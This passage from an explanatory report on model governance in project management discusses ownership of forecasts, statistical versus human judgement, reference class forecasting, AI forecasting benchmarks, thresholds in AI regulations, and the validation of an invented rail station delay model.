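The West Coast case gives the objection some support. In April 2012, after a critical review in March, the Department for Transport appointed a single senior responsible owner for its franchising programme. This was more than two months before the committee set the loans. But the owner was responsible for the whole programme and missed some of the relevant board meetings, and the project team had no formal reporting line to the role. Laidlaw told the department that this left relatively junior officials responsible for a complex procurement without credible senior oversight. Officials said they felt inhibited about raising serious risks, partly because some senior colleagues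 had seemed unwilling to listen.

The department had suspended some officials by the time the inquiry interviewed them, which shows how quickly attention can turn to individuals. Laidlaw named no officials and made no finding about whether any of them had behaved improperly, so the suspensions aren't evidence that the department blamed the wrong people.

The people Macpherson's team consulted disagreed about how much pressure to put on individuals. HM Treasury reports that one private organisation let the quality of checking affect bonuses, and that a public body took it into account in appraisals and promotions. The review favours a "no-blame" culture in which people are open about a model's limitations. In one department, modellers met regularly and each brought an error to explain. The two approaches can coexist if managers penalise people for skipping or hiding checks but not for reporting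 a mistake.

### Authority, information and time

Supporters of ownership reply that a person owns something only if she has the authority to change it, the information to judge it and enough time to do both. They therefore treat the objection that some owners are there only to sign as a reason to check these conditions before anyone accepts the role.

A team can start checking the owner's authority by reading the role description, which should state what the owner may stop and who, if anyone, may overrule her. A rehearsal would show more. The head of the programme office withdraws the station scores for one month while the sponsor watches what happens. The authority is real if the programme director signs a list chosen without the scores, but not if an analyst quietly emails them to the director anyway. The same applies to the model owner. Many of the people Macpherson's team spoke to wanted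 analysts to be able to say "no" when decision makers relied on a result more than the model justified.

Information is harder to judge, because an owner can receive plenty of reports and still miss the one that matters. In July 2012 outside reviewers spent three days on the West Coast project and gave it a green rating. The rating reassured senior managers, though the National Audit Office notes that the reviewers had not set out to check the modelling or the calculations. A sponsor could ask the model owner what the last check left out, because an owner who can't answer is relying on the rating alone.

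A sponsor could also pick a complaint that a station manager made last month and find out when the use owner heard about it. On the West Coast project, the department hid bidders' names from decision makers to prevent bias. The senior responsible owner and others learned who the preferred bidder was from Virgin's letters of complaint, and on advice took no further part in the award decision. The auditors thought the owner and the others could still have scrutinised the process. Project teams rarely have that rule, but complaints about a model often go to a help desk or to the vendor, and the owner may never see them.

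An owner who has everything else can still fail for lack of time. Before the meeting that set the West Coast loans, committee members received a paper with blank columns for the risk adjustments, and the figures arrived only just before they met. Essick's rule in *AI Accountability Is Already PM Work* (2026) is that a person owns the final answer. Essick also describes a smaller case, from clinical trials, in which that person was short of time. A team member used an approved AI tool to draft an answer to a supplier's question. The tool lacked context that the team member had, and the answer went out with a mistake. Senior reviewers caught the error and corrected it with the supplier.

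The use owner's diary gives a rough check on whether she has enough time to review the scores. If she has three hours a month for 60 station scores, she has three minutes for each. That may be enough to see that a station is underground and should have no score, but not to read its last three progress reports and judge whether 15% is believable. If the programme can't give her more time, she could look closely only at the stations near the cut-off for a review, plus a few low-scoring stations picked at random. With 12 stations, she would have 15 minutes for each.

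## The case for following the forecast unless there is a stated reason not to

After spending her 15 minutes on a station that scored 15%, the use owner may think 40% would be more accurate because the station's manager sounded worried. People in the statistical-forecasting tradition would tell her to leave the score alone unless she can name something specific that the model doesn't take into account. They accept that forecasts are often wrong, but they think people depart from sound forecasts too often, so anyone who wants to depart from one should have to justify it.

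This view assumes that the forecast is sound, which means at least that it has been more accurate than a simple method on finished projects. It also does not change who is accountable, because a programme director who follows a score has still decided to do so.

### Comparing people with formulas

The argument goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A clinician can predict how a patient will do by weighing the test results and case history in her head or by putting the same facts into a formula. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

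Grove and Meehl later extended the comparison to 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They counted a prediction as clinical if someone reached it by informal thought, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and as mechanical if it came from a fixed procedure such as an equation. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which pooled the studies' results statistically, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction was substantially better in 6–16% and the two were close in the rest.

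The advantage held across tasks and regardless of the judges' experience. This matters for projects because a director's long experience is a common reason for setting a forecast aside. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, so a use owner who has just talked to a worried manager should be wary of overriding the forecast. A common explanation is that people collect information well but combine it inconsistently, giving the same fact different weight on different days.

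All these studies concerned human health and behaviour, so they are indirect evidence about building programmes. They also compared a clinician with a formula, and neither matches a manager who sees the score and may depart from it. She could in principle beat both if she departed from the score only when she was right. Supporters count the many near-ties in the formula's favour because a formula is cheap to run and easy to check. An opponent could fairly answer that letting people decide did little harm in those cases.

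### Forecasting from finished projects

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, applies the same thinking to projects and retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

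The expert had known about the other teams all along but had not used them in his own estimate. Estimating from the details of the job in hand is called the inside view, and estimating from how similar jobs turned out is the outside view. Reference class forecasting is a systematic way of taking the outside view, and it has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
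2. Set out the distribution of their results, such as how far each went over its approved cost.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Suppose a station upgrade is estimated to cost £10 million, and the rail company has reliable cost records for 20 comparable upgrades.

| Overrun on the approved cost | Finished upgrades |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Up to 15% | 6 |
| More than 15%, up to 40% | 6 |
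| More than 40%, up to 90% | 4 |

Ten of the 20 overran by no more than 15%, so the station would have about an even chance of staying within a budget of £11.5 million. Sixteen overran by no more than 40%, so a budget of £14 million would raise that chance to about four in five. Planners call these figures P50 and P80. The sponsor chooses between them based on how much risk of overspending the company will accept.

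The station's manager may say that his project is better run than most and will overrun by only 5%. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version of the method that allows for such a judgement but treats it as probably optimistic. The correction moves his figure towards the class average by an amount that depends on how well such guesses have predicted results in the past. If the average overrun was 25%, and managers' early guesses have had a correlation of 0.4 with the results, he keeps 40% of the 20-point difference. The forecast becomes 25 − (0.4 × 20), or 17%, which is £11.7 million. If past guesses had no correlation with the results, the forecast would be the average of 25%.

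The station delay model works on a similar principle but weighs several features of each project instead of treating all projects as one class. In its control sample, 12 of 40 stations finished late, a base rate of 30%. A station that scores 15% therefore has half the usual predicted risk of finishing late.

### How the method entered UK project approval

The transport projects that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied cost more than forecast, even after allowing for inflation. The average overrun was 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 44.7% for rail. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data or crude models were the main cause, the errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. They did neither over 70 years of cost data. He attributes them to optimism bias, in which planners deceive themselves, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately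 understate costs to win approval. This is also a reason to be cautious about claims that a better forecasting model will reduce the errors.

In its 2003 Green Book, a guide to appraising public spending proposals, HM Treasury told government appraisers to correct explicitly for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the percentages to add to transport estimates. In the summer of 2004 the department and the Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects. Flyvbjerg calls this the first practical use of reference class forecasting. He designed the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, and its adoption isn't evidence that it improved forecasts.

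The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, requires appraisers to adjust for optimism bias at the outset by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on their organisation's past forecast errors and also consider similar proposals elsewhere. An organisation without such evidence can use the generic values in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias.

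As the plans develop, appraisers reduce the Green Book's adjustment for optimism bias in proportion to the risk they have prevented. A team can justify a reduction by paying for ground surveys that remove a risk of unexpected pipes, but not by feeling confident. Supporters of the forecast want a very similar rule for models, under which teams start from the record of past projects and depart from it only for a reason that others can check. The Green Book applies to public spending proposals, so a private rail company can adopt the rule but is not bound by it. The rule also does not cover what happens when a manager overrides a model.

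### AI forecasters and human experts in 2026

Meehl's formulas were simple sums, but today's forecasters include language models that search for news and reason about it. By July 2026, several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's test, ForecastBench, takes some of its questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

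*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It points out that the human figures date from 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Another weakness is that the forecasters see the market's price on questions taken from markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant had reliably beaten that price by 11 August, and neither had the superforecasters.

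A competition with current human forecasts gives firmer evidence. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten. The best AI systems now forecast general questions about as well as expert humans, but a project team can't assume that the system it buys will do so.

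Nobody has shown the same for project cost and delay. These competitions concern public events, whereas a station's finishing date depends on progress reports and contracts that outsiders never see. Studies of projects have mostly not compared AI with human planners. The 23–31% improvement that Mirjalili and colleagues reported was over other algorithms. *AI in Construction Management* (2026) describes a model, built with the construction company NCC, that updates its forecast for a single power line project every week. Its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the data, but that figure doesn't show whether the project's own planners would have done worse. A direct test would give the AI and the planners the same early information about a set of projects and compare both sets of forecasts with the results.

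Project decisions also depend on conditional questions, such as whether a station is more likely to finish on time if the programme office reviews it than if it is left alone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. He writes that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional ones, and that the experts he consulted still rated it below the best superforecasters on them. A good forecast of which stations will be late therefore doesn't show which ones a review would help.

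### What a team would write down

On this view, a team should record the forecast before anyone discusses it. Once people have decided what they want to do, they are tempted to rerun the model with slightly different inputs until the forecast supports their decision. Anyone who overrides the recorded forecast writes down their own figure and the reason for it. When the project finishes, somebody adds the result and notes which figure was closer.

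| Forecast before discussion | Override | Reason | Result | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | Main contractor became insolvent on 3 March | Five months late | Override |
| 70% | 30% | Strong manager | Four months late | Forecast |
| 65% | 25% | Disputed design approved since the last progress report | On time | Override |

Even APM's *AI vs human intuition*, a blog post that leaves much more room for judgement, advises teams to track when the machine was right and when intuition was. Nobody could do that without the second column, because the manager who lowered 70% to 30% would probably remember only thinking that the station was in some danger.

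A single row is weak evidence, because about one in seven stations that score 15% should finish late even if the model is perfect. The programme office would need a year or more of overrides before it could tell whose overrides improved on the forecast. Raised scores are also harder to judge than lowered ones. If reviewers look at a station because someone raised its score, and they fix the problem, the station finishes on time and the override wrongly looks like a mistake.

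### When a person knows a decisive fact

The best-known objection comes from Meehl himself. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

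The insolvent contractor is a broken leg for the station model, which has no data on contractors' finances. Holders of this view agree that the programme director should override the score, but they worry that people too readily believe they have found another such case. Suppose a manager reviews 100 yes-or-no forecasts and knows a decisive fact in five cases where the model is wrong. She reverses those five, and another 20 where she only thinks she knows better. If the model was right in 14 of those 20, reversing them loses 14 correct answers and gains six, a net loss of eight. That outweighs the five she gained, so she would have done better never to intervene, even though she spotted every genuine exception.

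They would therefore accept a reason only if it names a fact that someone else can check, that the model did not have, and that is strong enough to change the forecast by itself. "Main contractor became insolvent on 3 March" would qualify, but "strong manager" would not, since many of the late stations in the records presumably had strong managers too. If the same fact keeps appearing in overrides, the model owner should try to add it to the model. An obvious candidate would be moving utility lines, which the station model is known to handle badly.

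A language model changes this argument somewhat, because a manager can tell it about the insolvency and ask for a new forecast. That removes some of the need for overrides, but it gives the manager a less visible way to influence the result. She may mention the approved design but forget to mention the strike. The team would have to keep the first forecast and a note of what she added, or the revised figure would look as if the model had produced it without her input.

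This reply is persuasive about vague reasons, but less so about experienced people who notice real trouble before they can say what it is. A use owner who feels uneasy about a score could look for a fact to support her concern, and leave the score unchanged until she finds one.

### Sponsors who override in one direction

A sponsor who wants a project approved can easily write down a reason for a lower risk score. If any plausible reason is enough, the rule improves the documentation without making decisions less optimistic.

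Supporters answer that the record will expose a sponsor who habitually lowers the forecast risk, even when each reason looks respectable. If 11 of a sponsor's 12 overrides lowered the risk, somebody should ask why. The model may overstate risk, in which case most corrections should be downwards. But if most of those 11 projects finished late, the sponsor was wrong, and the board has grounds for asking somebody with no stake in the project to approve any further override.

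Flyvbjerg argues that a reference class bypasses both optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, because nobody has to imagine how the project will go. That seems too strong for deliberate misrepresentation. A sponsor can argue for a flattering class of past projects, or station managers can file rosier progress reports. Either would lower the score without an override, so a log of overrides would not catch it. The sponsor should not choose the class, and somebody should check the reports against the site.

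### Projects with no close precedent

APM recommends relying on contextual judgement and experience in novel situations, with the AI's output as guidance. This makes sense because a forecast based on data from ordinary stations is of little use for the first tunnel of its kind.

Supporters reply that far more managers claim to be in this position than are actually in it. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) calls the habit "uniqueness bias" and cites a finding that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others. The proposed explanation is that these managers think they have nothing to learn from other projects. But the managers may also have been right, and performed worse because unusual projects are harder. Flyvbjerg notes that most projects that are new to an organisation still use familiar technology, so somebody else has usually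 built something like them. The outside view helps most where the organisation has no experience of its own to correct its optimism.

Some projects, such as fusion power plants, have no completed examples to compare against. Planners on STEP, the UK's programme to build a fusion plant, therefore combined nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport schemes into a mixed reference class. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes this as a way to make up for the missing history. A sponsor can learn from a mixed class that novel, complex projects tend to overrun, and roughly by how much. But choosing which projects to include is a judgement, and no one can check it against fusion plants until some exist. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view can miss extreme results that have no precedent.

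The 12 underground and listed stations fall somewhere between these cases, as the station model gives no forecast for them. Before turning to the managers' opinions, the programme office could ask other railways how many of their underground and listed stations finished more than three months late. If 14 of 30 did, the office could start each of the 12 at about a 47% chance of the same delay and require a reason for any other figure.

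## How much influence should bring the controls into force

Testing a model, naming its owners and giving a reason for every departure from its forecast all take time. The rail company can justify the effort for the station scores, but probably not for software that tidies up meeting minutes. It needs a rule for deciding which outputs get the controls. People who want few controls would apply them only to outputs that more or less make the decision, while others would apply them to any output that makes a real difference to it.

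### Four tests now in use

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, sets a low bar for influence. A model's output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the bill's wording) and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

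The act applies only when the technology processes personal data and the decision concerns a person's education, employment, housing, borrowing, insurance, health care or essential government services. For decisions from 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people that they use such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The act would not apply to choosing which station to review or how much money to hold in reserve, even if the rail company did business in Colorado, because these are not decisions about an individual.

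"More than trivial" is open to interpretation, and in August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings. An output counts on the stricter reading even if other factors mattered more, but may not count on the looser one if independent evidence played a significantly larger role. Suppose a director sends reviewers to a station mainly because the contractor has walked off the site, and a score of 70% removes her remaining doubt. If the same test applied to projects, the score would count on the stricter reading but might not on the looser one.

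The department's October draft adopted the looser reading, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. That reading treats an output as trivial unless it is a "substantial factor". Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the phrase comes from the 2024 law that the new act replaced. The state's attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January.

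In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies judge how much a model matters to a bank's business by combining its exposure with its purpose. Exposure is the significance of the model's output to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the model is used for and how important that use is, and models used to manage financial risk generally count as riskier than others. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance is intended for banks and does not set an enforceable standard even for them.

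The Australian Government's policy for its own agencies is binding and covers any AI use that meets any one of several tests. One test is whether the AI materially influences administrative decisions. The policy also covers a use if its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm, or if the AI is designed to use personal data. A tool can therefore be in scope even if it has little influence on any decision. The policy's list of definitions does not include "materially influence", so agencies have to interpret the phrase themselves.

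The US federal government sets the highest threshold of the four. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-25-21, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment, safety or critical infrastructure. AI whose output contributes to such a decision but is not a principal basis for it falls below the threshold. A use can still be high-impact when a human oversees it.

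The memo binds federal agencies and covers AI that others use on their behalf. AGORA's policy tracker entry, *Memo 25-21*, lists it as enacted, and PolicyRisk, a less authoritative site, listed it as in force in May 2026. An agency should still check for later changes, since the executive order that preceded the OCC's framework for bank examiners dates from October.

A project team can choose how much influence triggers the controls separately from how much work they require, so a low bar doesn't have to mean heavy work. Vought requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, have someone independent review an impact assessment, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Colorado's act covers weaker influence but mostly requires notices, explanations and records. California's privacy rules, which also start to apply on 1 January, follow the federal pattern. Zweifel-Keegan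 (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, but generally require businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal.

### The case for light controls

People who favour light controls argue that projects' existing tolerances, approval gates and assurance reviews work the same way whether bad advice came from a model, a consultant or an optimistic manager. If a contingency forecast is too low, spending will eventually pass the tolerance and the manager will have to go to the sponsor. Board members are used to questioning the figures in a business case. A second set of controls just for models would repeat much of this and could distract people from asking whether the advice is any good.

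Paperwork also takes time away from reviewing the outputs. If the use owner spent ten minutes documenting each of the 48 station scores, she would need eight hours a month, but she has only three hours to review them. She might reasonably stop using the scores, or fill in the forms without reading them.

Industry groups make similar arguments about Colorado. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warns that the act's broad wording could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, points out that a model's score is often one input among documented rules that lenders apply consistently. Projects have such rules too. If the rail company reviews every station whose design changes after approval, the score does not affect whether it reviews those stations.

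In an announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the US federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". He was promoting the government's new policy, so his remark is better evidence of the government's position than of why adoption was slow.

Supporters can also point to what lawmakers and supervisors did in 2026. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* describes the new act as "decidedly narrower" than the 2024 law. The new act drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. According to FPF, a privacy think tank, several of the revisions came from a working group the governor set up to address concerns about the earlier law. The bank supervisors drew on 15 years of experience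 to replace their guidance with a version that puts more emphasis on tailoring the work to the risk.

These changes are clearer evidence for lighter duties than for a higher threshold. Colorado's legislators removed much of what businesses had to do, yet CCIA still considers the threshold too low. The size of the burden is also uncertain. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

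### The case for catching weaker influence

Existing governance can only catch mistakes in the work that reaches it. Suppose the rail company has 50 investment proposals. A model ranks them, the programme office sends the top 20 to the investment board, and the board funds 12. Even if the board's members never looked at the ranking, the model and the office's cut-off had already eliminated 30 proposals. No gate or tolerance will reveal a mistake among those 30, because those projects never start and so can't run late.

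The Colorado Department of Law addresses a similar problem in decisions about people. Under both of its interpretations, it would presume that an output about a person materially influenced a decision if the output screened the information that reached the decision-maker and was consistent with the decision. The business would then have to show that the output was only a minor factor.

Influence can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In January the programme office chooses ten stations for review and then glances at the scores. In March somebody sorts the spreadsheet by score to save time. By June the office is choosing the ten stations at the top of the list. If the company classified the scores as unimportant in January and never revisited that classification, its records would be wrong by June.

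Even Vought, who sets the highest threshold, recognises that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, or when the people involved don't know how far it influenced them. The Australian Government leaves incidental uses out of its policy but expects them to grow.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that many of Colorado's draft rules would let businesses keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The looser reading of "trivial" seems to allow this, because a manager with plenty of other evidence can always say that it mattered more than the score, and nobody else can easily show otherwise.

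Crenshaw's objection that the state's presumption confuses agreement with influence is a good one. A trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the model, and this will happen more often the more accurate the model is. For example, if a station's contractor had walked off the site, the director would send reviewers whether the score was 70% or 20%.

The programme office could measure the influence more directly. For one month, it would choose ten stations to review before anyone opened the new scores, then open the scores and revise the list. If four of the ten stations changed, the scores clearly affect the outcome. If none changed over several months, the office could fairly call the scores' influence trivial. The test isn't perfect, because people may remember last month's scores, but it is better evidence than asking managers how much they rely on the model.

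A low threshold can address both sides' concerns if most uses above it need only modest controls. Hidden rankings and gradually increasing reliance are reasons to set the threshold low. The burden of paperwork is a good reason to ask little of minor uses, but it doesn't justify leaving them off the list altogether.

### Five uses compared

The table shows how the four tests apply to five uses of models in projects when the rail company borrows each test as a pattern. Colorado's act covers only decisions about individuals, but that limit is set aside for the first four uses. Several answers are judgements that a lawyer or supervisor could dispute.

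| Use | Colorado's act | SR 26-2 | Australian policy | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted status report | No, if it contains no rating | Immaterial | Usually no | No |
| Risk score that selects reviews | Yes | Moderately material | Probably, if a missed delay could do real harm | Probably not |
| Ranked investment list | Yes | Highly material | Probably | Only if the ranking is a principal basis for the choice and the effects are significant |
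| Contingency forecast | Yes, if it changes the reserve | Highly material | Probably, for large sums | Probably not |
| Tool that assigns named people | Yes for jobs or pay, no for routine scheduling | Usually immaterial | Yes, because it uses personal data | Presumed yes, if the output is a principal basis for reassigning staff |

The tests come closest to agreeing on the status report. SR 26-2 would exclude a language model, but a bank using the same reasoning would probably require few controls for a tool that drafts text for a manager to correct. It could require more if the tool also rated each project red, amber or green and the board discussed only the red ones. The Colorado General Assembly exempts tools that people use solely to draft or summarise, and rating projects goes beyond those uses.

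The risk score and the ranked list show the difference between a non-trivial factor and a principal basis. Suppose the investment board sees all 50 proposals and weighs the model's ranking alongside safety and public demand. The ranking may tip the choice between two close proposals, which is enough to meet Colorado's test. It would probably not be a principal basis for the board's decision, so M-25-21 would not cover it.

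The contingency forecast matters most under the bank supervisors' test. If a station costs £10 million and the forecast leads the sponsor to hold another £4 million in reserve, doing the same for 60 similar stations would tie up £240 million. A poor forecast could therefore leave other programmes short of money. Yet the forecast would probably fall outside M-25-21, because the size of a reserve seldom has a significant effect on rights or safety.

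The tests differ most on the tool that assigns people. Little money depends on which engineer goes to which station, so a bank supervisor might consider the tool immaterial. Vought, by contrast, includes the "reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams" among the uses that federal agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency that disagrees must give its reasons in writing.

In Colorado, the answer depends on how a work assignment affects the person. The Colorado General Assembly's act counts employees as consumers but excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially influence matters such as selection or pay. Moving an engineer from Tuesday to Wednesday would normally fall outside the act, but scoring engineers to decide who gets a better-paid post may well be covered. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment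 Decisions* (2026) tells employers to expect coverage if a tool ranks or scores people. A harder case is a tool that keeps giving one engineer minor jobs, so that she loses overtime and never gains the experience she needs for promotion. A company doing business in Colorado should take legal advice before using a tool that could do that.

### A classification that a team can record

None of the four tests works well alone for a project. A test based on money could miss the engineer's promotion, and one based on rights and safety could miss the £240 million. A team can combine them. It can use Colorado's two conditions to decide whether an output matters, and then use the stakes to decide how much work to do. The team should treat decisions about named people separately because the law may apply to them.

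| Class | When it applies | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | The output is at most a trivial factor, or has no effect on the outcome. | Lists the use and the name of its owner. |
| Moderate | The output affects a choice that stays within the project's or programme's tolerance, and the decision owner still sees every option. | Names all three owners, tests the model on finished projects and keeps one decision record for each round of choices. |
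| Major | The output affects a choice beyond that tolerance or one that is hard to reverse, or it removes options before the decision owner sees them. | Adds an independent validation, a record for each decision and an escalation threshold. |
| Personal | The output affects a named person's job, pay or assignment. | Takes legal advice before the first use, then applies the controls for a major use. |

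If more than one class fits, the team should apply the controls for all of them. The status report would be incidental and the risk score would be moderate. The ranked list would be major if the office shortens it before the board meets. The contingency forecast would also be major if the reserve exceeds what the programme can approve itself.

The team should classify each use in advance instead of waiting to see how each decision turns out. Colorado's presumption depends partly on whether the decision matched the output. That makes sense for complaints about past decisions, but a programme office has to know which controls to apply before it chooses next month's reviews.

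An organisation also has to reassess an AI's influence when the AI or its use changes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells Australian agencies to tick every scope criterion that applies and to revise their answers when data sources, functionality or user groups change. Vought counts a significant change in context, scope or purpose as a modification of the AI, even if the software stays the same. That definition would have covered the West Coast franchise model, which officials reused for a different job. The Federal Reserve recommends considering extra analysis and reviewing the existing controls when a bank extends a model to a new use.

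The record for the station scores could fit on half a page.

| Entry | Station delay scores |
|---|---|
| Use | Helping to choose each month's assurance reviews |
| Class | Moderate |
| Reason | The scores changed four of ten reviews in a one-month test. The programme director sees all 60 stations, including the 12 without scores, and can choose again next month. |
| Classified by | Head of the programme office, 1 December 2026 |
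| Changes that require a fresh look | Somebody wants to use the scores for budgets, cancellations or decisions about staff. The director's list leaves out low-scoring stations. A new group receives the scores. The model or its data change. A repeat of the test shows that the scores change more than six of ten reviews. |
| Next look, if nothing changes sooner | 1 June 2027 |

If the finance team asks for the scores in February to help set budgets, the current use can continue, but the scores can't be used for budgeting until the head of the programme office has classified that use.

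## Whether a test on finished projects shows that a model helps

Moderate and major uses of a model both call for a test on finished projects. The test shows whether the model would have forecast those projects better than another method. It can't show on its own that the model helps, because even a good forecast of delay helps only if somebody acts on it and the action works.

In the invented station programme, version 2.1 of the delay model expires at the end of October 2027. By then the head of analysis has built version 3 from the records of all 140 earlier upgrades. She can test it on 50 newer upgrades that the company's regional teams ran outside the programme without seeing any scores. Twenty of these finished more than three months late.

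### What to settle before the test

The use owner first states what the scores are for and which mistake matters most. Here the scores help to choose which stations to review, so the worst mistake is a low score for a station that then runs late. An unnecessary review takes only a few days of a manager's time. But a model could catch every late station by flagging all 50, so she also fixes the number of flags at 25, the most that reviewers could have handled. If the finance team wanted to use the scores for budgets, the company would need a different test that measured the error in pounds.

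The analyst then draws the control sample by date, so the 50 test upgrades all began in 2025, after the last of the 140 had finished. The Federal Reserve mentions both out-of-sample testing, which uses cases the model has not seen, and out-of-time testing, which uses cases from a different period. A random draw from the same years provides only out-of-sample testing. Suppose a steel shortage delayed most upgrades in 2022. A model built on half of that year's upgrades would do well on the other half, although nobody forecasting in 2021 could have known about the shortage.

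Later information can also leak in through the inputs. The analyst needs each project's records as they stood when somebody would have used the score, but many systems keep only the latest figures. In a finished project's file, the "estimated final cost" may already include the overrun. In *Prediction of Cost Overruns in Building Construction Projects (Non-Residential Use)*, a thesis from the National University of Colombia, the strongest predictors of an overrun included the estimated final budget. That is a fair input if somebody recorded it early, but a figure from near the end of the project almost gives away the answer. The thesis used K-fold cross-validation, which splits the projects into groups and tests the model on each group after building it on the others. Cross-validation wouldn't expose this problem, because the leaked figure would be in every group.

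The model should be compared with a forecasting method the programme could use instead. The weakest baseline gives every upgrade the same probability of finishing late. A better one uses the project type. In the company's older records, 55% of upgrades with structural work, such as a new footbridge, finished late, compared with 25% of the rest, so this baseline gives each new upgrade the figure for its type. The managers' own forecasts would be a tougher test if anyone had recorded them at the time.

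The use owner also has to set the pass mark before the result is known. The owner decides that version 3 must catch at least three more late upgrades than the simple rule does with the same 25 reviews, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the work of maintaining it. Setting the target in advance makes it harder to present a disappointing result as a success. Khoshkonesh, Mohammadagha and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Simulation-Based Validation of an Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework*, list a 6% cut in overtime among the gains from an AI planning system on a Texas building. A companion paper, *Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025), says the target was 10% and was only partially met.

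### The model against a simple rule

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts. For each project, the analyst subtracts 1 from the forecast probability of lateness if the project was late, or 0 if it wasn't, and squares the result. She then averages the squares. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the project is late and 0.49 if it isn't.

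Forecasting 40% for all 50 upgrades gives a score of (20 × 0.36 + 30 × 0.16) ÷ 50, or 0.24. That score is slightly too favorable, because nobody knew in 2025 that 40% would be late. Forecasting the 30% rate from the earlier control sample would have given 0.25.

| Method | Brier score | Late upgrades among 25 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for every upgrade | 0.24 | 10 on average, if somebody picks 25 at random |
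| Simple rule by project type | 0.21 | 14 |
| Version 3 of the model | 0.20 | 15 |

Version 3 caught 15 of the 20 late upgrades, or 75%, and raised ten false alarms. Because there were only 20 late upgrades, the 95% interval for that rate runs from roughly 53% to 89%, so the model could miss nearly half of all late upgrades or only about one in nine.

The model did better than chance, since picking 25 upgrades at random would catch 15 or more late ones less than once in 200 tries. But it caught only one more late upgrade than the simple rule did, so it did not meet the use owner's pass mark.

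Because the two methods forecast the same projects, the analyst should measure the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. She can use the bootstrap, which means drawing 50 projects at random from the 50, allowing repeats, recalculating the gap, and doing this several thousand times. In this example the model's Brier score is better by about 0.01, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 in the rule's favour to 0.08 in the model's. If the real gap is about 0.01, she would need roughly 1,500 finished upgrades to distinguish it from chance.

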